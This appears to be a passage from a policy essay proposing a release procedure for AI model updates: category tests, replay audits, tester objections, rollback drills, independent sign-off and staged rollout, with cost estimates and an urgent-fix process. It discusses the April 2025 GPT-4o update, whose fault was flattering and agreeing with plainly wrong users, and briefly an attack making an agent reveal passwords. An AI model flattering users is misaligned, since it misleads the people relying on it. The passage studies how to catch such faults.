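2. Non-inferiority by category. The old and new versions answer the same questions in ten categories, based on the company's published description of how its model should behave. The new version can't be worse by more than a set margin in any of them, such as two percentage points for agreeing with users who are plainly wrong. The company also compares it with a fixed older version.
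3. Replay. Both versions answer 200,000 recent user messages, and an automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. Staff investigate any rate that rises by a factor of 1.5 or more.
4. Expert objections. Any of 20 named testers can stop the release by objecting in writing, even without a measurement. Staff then have five working days to build a test for the suspected fault. If the doubt remains, the release stays blocked unless the approver overrules the objection and records the reasons.
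5. Rehearsed rollback. In the month before the release, engineers practise switching live traffic between two existing versions and must finish within two hours.
6. Approval. A named head of model risk, who reports to a board committee and whose pay doesn't depend on launches, signs the release. The product team can appeal to the committee but can't overrule the decision.
7. Gradual rollout. The new version goes to more people in the steps shown below. Until the last step, agents must ask users before they delete files or send payments.

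| Step | People with the new version | Minimum wait before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | A few thousand | 3 days |
| 0.01 percent of users | 50,000 | 3 days |
| 1 percent | 5 million | 7 days |
| 10 percent | 50 million | 7 days |
| Everyone | 500 million | |

The category tests have to be large enough that a harmless update usually passes all ten. If the categories are independent, the update needs about a 98 percent chance of passing each test to have an 80 percent chance of passing them all. If the old version agrees with mistaken users 10 percent of the time and the margin is two points, the company needs about 7,100 conversations for each version in that category. Giving both versions the same questions should reduce this number.

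The absolute limits are less certain than they look. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, but only for tasks like those in the test. If agents do millions of tasks a day, a rate just below that could still mean thousands of failures a day. Agents therefore still have to ask before taking irreversible actions during the rollout, and a company might keep that requirement permanently for the most dangerous actions.

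### The GPT-4o update under this rule

The absolute limits would probably not have stopped the April 2025 update. Its main fault was flattery, and OpenAI had found no reason in its safety evaluations to hold it back.

The category tests would probably have stopped the sycophantic model. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so a list of categories based on that document would have included it. The main reason to base the list on a published document is that nobody then has to remember each risk before each launch. The test would still have needed conversations that brought out the sycophancy.

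A replay could have caught the update too, but only if the audit had treated flattery as misbehaviour.

An objection from one uneasy expert tester might also have blocked the launch while staff built a test. But testers who felt only that the model was slightly off might not have objected formally, especially if earlier objections had had no effect.

An approver from outside the product team might also have allowed the launch. They would have had less reason to favour it, but without a test of sycophancy, they could still have trusted the good results from users over the testers' concerns.

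A staged rollout could have limited the harm, though it would not have stopped the launch. Releasing the update to 1 percent of users would have produced about 1 percent as many complaints, so the fault might have gone unnoticed until the next step. At that step, 50 million people would have had the update instead of 500 million. Rehearsing the rollback might have shortened the 24 hours OpenAI needed to restore the old version.

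The Claude faults are a fairer test of the rule, because it's easy to design a rule that catches a known failure. The fault that appeared after an hour's break could have shown up during the waiting times, but the category tests would have missed it unless they included long pauses. The routing error of August 2025 affected so few requests at first that it would probably have passed every step. A company needs continuous checks of the live service as well as a release rule to catch a fault like that.

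### Cost, delay and urgent fixes

The rollout takes at least 20 days. If the outside evaluators also need 20 business days, an update takes about 48 days from the start of testing to full release. Five updates a year, about as many as OpenAI made to GPT-4o, would take 240 days if done one after another. This schedule is possible but leaves little room for problems. Documenting each step also takes time that engineers could spend fixing faults.

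In the earlier example, a good update is worth $1 million a day to users and a bad one costs them $20 million a day. Delaying each good update with a slow rollout would therefore cost users about $19 million. Catching a bad update after five days at the 1 percent step, instead of after five days of full release, would save them about $99 million. The slow rollout is therefore worth its cost only if at least one update in six is bad.

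A company could therefore keep the full schedule for new training and use a faster one for small changes to prompts or settings. A day at 1 percent and two days at 10 percent would cost about $2.8 million per good update. This would be worthwhile if about one change in 35 were bad, as long as the faults appeared within three days. The absolute limits shouldn't depend on this kind of calculation, because it averages losses against savings, and no later saving would make up for a disaster.

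Urgent security fixes need a different procedure. If attackers have found a way to make an agent reveal users' passwords, waiting 20 days could do more harm than a hurried repair. Rolling back won't help if the old version has the same weakness. In that case, the approver and the head of security could together allow a narrow change, such as adding a filter or switching off one tool. Engineers would run the automated tests in hours, roll out the fix over a day, and complete the remaining checks within two weeks. If they missed that deadline, the permission would expire, and the affected feature would stay off until they finished.

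The EU code seems to allow a faster procedure for urgent repairs, because a repair that only removes a weakness wouldn't normally undermine the company's earlier case for accepting the risk. Bank supervisors also allow urgent exceptions with temporary controls. However, a product team in a hurry might describe an ordinary update as urgent. To discourage this, the company could exclude updates that involve new training from the fast procedure and have its outside auditor review every exception.
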